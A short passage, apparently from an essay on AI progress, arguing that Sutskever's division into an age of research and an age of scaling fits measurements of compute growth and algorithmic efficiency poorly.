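The measurements fit his periods poorly. Training compute grew at a steady rate from 2010 to 2022, so researchers were scaling up just as quickly during most of his age of research. Algorithms also kept improving during his age of scaling. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year, close to the rates other studies found for earlier periods. His division may describe what researchers and investors paid attention to better than what produced the progress.

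The model of Whitfill and colleagues suggests that if new algorithms depend on experiments, an age of research also needs growing computing power. Slower growth would then delay the ideas that are supposed to replace that growth. Sutskever could answer that two GPUs were enough for AlexNet, although the researchers who built it drew on years of earlier trials that had taken a lot of computing power.
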